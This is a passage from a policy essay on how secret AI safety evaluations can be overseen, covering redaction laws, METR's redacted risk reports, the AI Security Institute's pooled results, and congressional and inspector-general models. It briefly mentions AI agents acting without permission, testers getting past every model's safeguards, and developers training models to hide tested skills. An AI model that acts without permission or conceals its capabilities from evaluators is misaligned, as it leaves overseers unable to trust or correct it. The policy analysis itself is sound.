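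Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach to redaction. The earlier version was better designed, because developers who know an official might look have a reason to redact honestly from the start. But the official would have needed enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad excuse for a redaction, and few people in state offices have it.

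Neither law would have done much about the redactions in METR's November report, because both laws govern documents that a developer has to publish, and METR's report was a voluntary exercise by an outside group. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that the early transparency laws don't focus on measures of how far AI is automating its own development. The public gets such evidence almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

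The METR agreement also improved on the statutes by letting METR say whether a conclusion depended on what Anthropic had removed. California requires a developer to say why it removed something, but not whether its conclusions depend on it. A legislature could require both. A developer would then have to state, for example, that it had masked two paragraphs to protect a trade secret and that its claim of low risk relied on them. Readers would know where to be sceptical without learning the trade secret.

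### Pooled and anonymous results

A tester can also publish real results without naming the company behind each model, as Britain's AI Security Institute does in some of its work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It reports that the leading models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024. The institute also found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. Finding one took about 40 times as much expert effort for the later of two models released six months apart.

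These figures could inform a decision about how much to spend on cyber defence. The institute mostly left out the models' names, so a criminal can't use the figures to choose a model and a hospital can't use them to decide which to avoid. The institute also didn't publish the working attacks or the full set of test questions.

This follows a policy the institute set out in early 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It said it would publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary and sensitive information and anything related to national security. It would also keep details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor their models to the tests. The institute is not a regulator and depends largely on companies for early access to their models, so it has a strong interest in not embarrassing them.

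Publishing only an average across models can hide the most dangerous one. If four models each complete a dangerous task 10% of the time and a fifth completes it 60% of the time, the average is 20%, a third of the fifth model's rate. Publishing the highest score as well would solve most of this problem without naming anyone.

Anonymity is also hard to preserve when so few companies build frontier models. If a chart shows an unnamed model's score and release month, specialists can often identify the model. The institute's July assessment of Kimi K3, conducted jointly with CAISI, named the Chinese model but averaged the results of the leading American ones. This gave the American developers some anonymity, although an average over a handful of well-known models still reveals a good deal about each of them.

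For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, might act without permission. Each company received a private report and then approved which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the companies' redactions were important to its conclusions. The companies may have been more willing to take part because their competitors faced the same scrutiny.

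Outsiders can do little to check a pooled figure. If the institute scored one model wrongly, the developer would have no public number to dispute, and nobody else could repeat the test. Ministers are responsible for the institute and parliamentary committees can question its staff, but a committee would struggle to find a mistake in an average without the individual scores.

California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and exempts those reports from its public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises the incidents. If only two or three companies had reported anything, the office would have to choose between a summary that identified them and one too vague to be useful.

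### Committees and inspectors

A legislature can examine secrets on its own initiative. In the United States, the House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies and read classified material that other members of Congress rarely see, though their main difficulty is telling anyone else what they have found.

In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but did not feel free to say so. The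 public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the mass collection of telephone records.

Wyden had done everything the rules comfortably allowed. He had read the secret material, objected to it and given the official responsible a chance to tell the truth, but his warning was easy to ignore because it lacked details.

Congress can publish secrets over an agency's objection. Since 1976 the Senate intelligence committee has been able to vote to disclose classified information if it thinks the public interest requires it. The president then has five days to object, and if he does, the full Senate can decide. In January 2018 the Republican majority on the House intelligence committee used a similar rule to vote for the release of a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Democrats' rebuttal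 came out three weeks after the memo, with redactions. The episode suggests that a committee can overcome secrecy when its majority has a political reason to, so this power is not a reliable safeguard.

Negotiation is more common, and it is slow. In April 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted to publish the summary of its investigation into the CIA's treatment of prisoners. The summary was about 500 pages, and the full report, of more than 6,700 pages, remains classified. The committee argued with the CIA and the White House over redactions until December, which gave the agency under investigation a large say in what the public would read about it. An eight-month delay would matter even more for an analysis of an AI model, since the developer might have replaced the model by then.

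British law requires the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament to send its reports to the prime minister before publication and to remove anything the prime minister considers harmful to the work of the intelligence agencies. Each report must state whether the committee has removed anything for this reason, and the committee marks the gaps with asterisks. This requirement is close to METR's right to disclose redactions, but it has the advantage of being in a statute, so no company or agency can negotiate it away.

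The prime minister can also delay publication. The committee gave Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the report did not appear until July 2020, after the December general election.

Inspectors general do similar work inside the American executive branch. They can examine an agency's records, including classified ones, and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general could ask why CAISI stopped publishing, and the NSA's could check whether the agency applied its threshold in the same way to every company. Inspectors general often publish unclassified versions of their findings. They can't order an agency to change its decision, and the president can remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in one night in January 2025.

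The AI review framework is held by the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general to review it. Congress could ask for the text, and its members could read any classified part, but someone would have to insist on getting it.

Congressional committees may have more freedom with a company's secrets than with the government's. Mowshowitz supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and urged members to read METR's full report. A committee that obtained the report this way would not be a party to METR's agreement with Anthropic, so it could decide for itself how much to release. Trade secrets are not classified, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued or prosecuted for what they say in its proceedings. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee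 might release too much, since publishing a roadmap for faster AI research carries the same risk whoever does it. It would be sensible for members to first read the report in a closed session with technical staff.

### Publishing the procedure but not the threshold

All the arrangements described so far depend on a trusted person reading what the public cannot. A simpler approach would be to write the document so that most of it can be public. For the White House framework, that would mean publishing who decides, how long they may take, how they choose trusted partners and how a company can appeal, while withholding the threshold and the test questions.

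Neil Chilson and Protect Democracy have quite different aims, but both made roughly this distinction. The executive order allows this, since it does not require the framework itself to be classified.

The government has done this before with a subject at least as sensitive. When American agencies discover a flaw in widely used software, they decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret to use against foreign targets. The procedure for deciding was itself secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it in 2014 and obtained a redacted copy.

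In November 2017 the White House published a full charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which agencies use to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The charter names the participating agencies and lists the questions they must consider, such as how many people use the software and how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw. It does not discuss particular flaws. If the agencies keep a flaw secret, they must reconsider the decision every year.

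There is a little evidence that the yearly review has an effect. According to a one-page government summary that Wyden's office released in early 2025, the agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which they had already considered in earlier years. The summary did not include the number of flaws the agencies kept, so outsiders cannot work out what share they disclose.

Under the charter, agreements with foreign or private partners, including nondisclosure agreements, can also keep a flaw out of the process. This exception would be a serious problem for AI, because most of the sensitive facts in a review of frontier models come from companies under such agreements. If the framework contained the same exception, the published rules might describe a procedure that seldom applied. A public version would therefore need to include how often officials had used any exception, even if it gave no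 names.

Officials could object that procedures also reveal what the government tests. If the rules required a nuclear weapons laboratory to approve every result, a reader would learn that the tests covered nuclear weapons. A spy could use a published timetable to work out when an unreleased model was likely to be on government computers. And a developer who knew which skills officials examined could train a model to hide those skills and neglect the rest.

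This objection is right in principle but has limited force here. The order already discloses what the classified tests are about, who decides, and how long the government may have a model. Newspapers have published much of the remaining outline from leaks of the August briefing. The objection is stronger for details such as which laboratory stores the models, but officials could redact those without redacting the rest of the page.

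Even if an analysis withholds only the threshold, officials may still judge companies by a standard those companies can't see. The Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, which estimate whether large American banks would survive a severe recession, raised a similar problem. The Fed published the recession scenario in advance and each bank's result afterwards, but for years it kept important details of its models secret, partly to keep banks from arranging their business to suit the models. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that they could not plan for or challenge a calculation they couldn't see. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them.

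An AI developer would have the same complaint if officials told it that its model was covered and gave no reason. Officials could address most of that complaint by giving the company its own result and an explanation in confidence, and by letting it appeal to cleared specialists who had not set the threshold. Outsiders who suspected that the threshold was too high and let dangerous models through would still have to wait until the secrecy ended to find out.

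The usual ten years for classified information is far too long here, but officials can instead tie declassification to an event, most naturally the adoption of a new threshold. Knowing the old threshold then no longer helps developers stay below the limit. Researchers could check which models the old threshold caught and which it missed, and tell officials before they repeat the mistake.

An agency might renew the secrecy each time, arguing that the old threshold would help people guess the new one. Sometimes that would be true, so a fixed limit on renewals would be better than banning them. Release should also be automatic, because the government's final appeals panel has such a long backlog that a threshold from 2026 would probably be long out of date by the time someone had requested it, received no answer and appealed.
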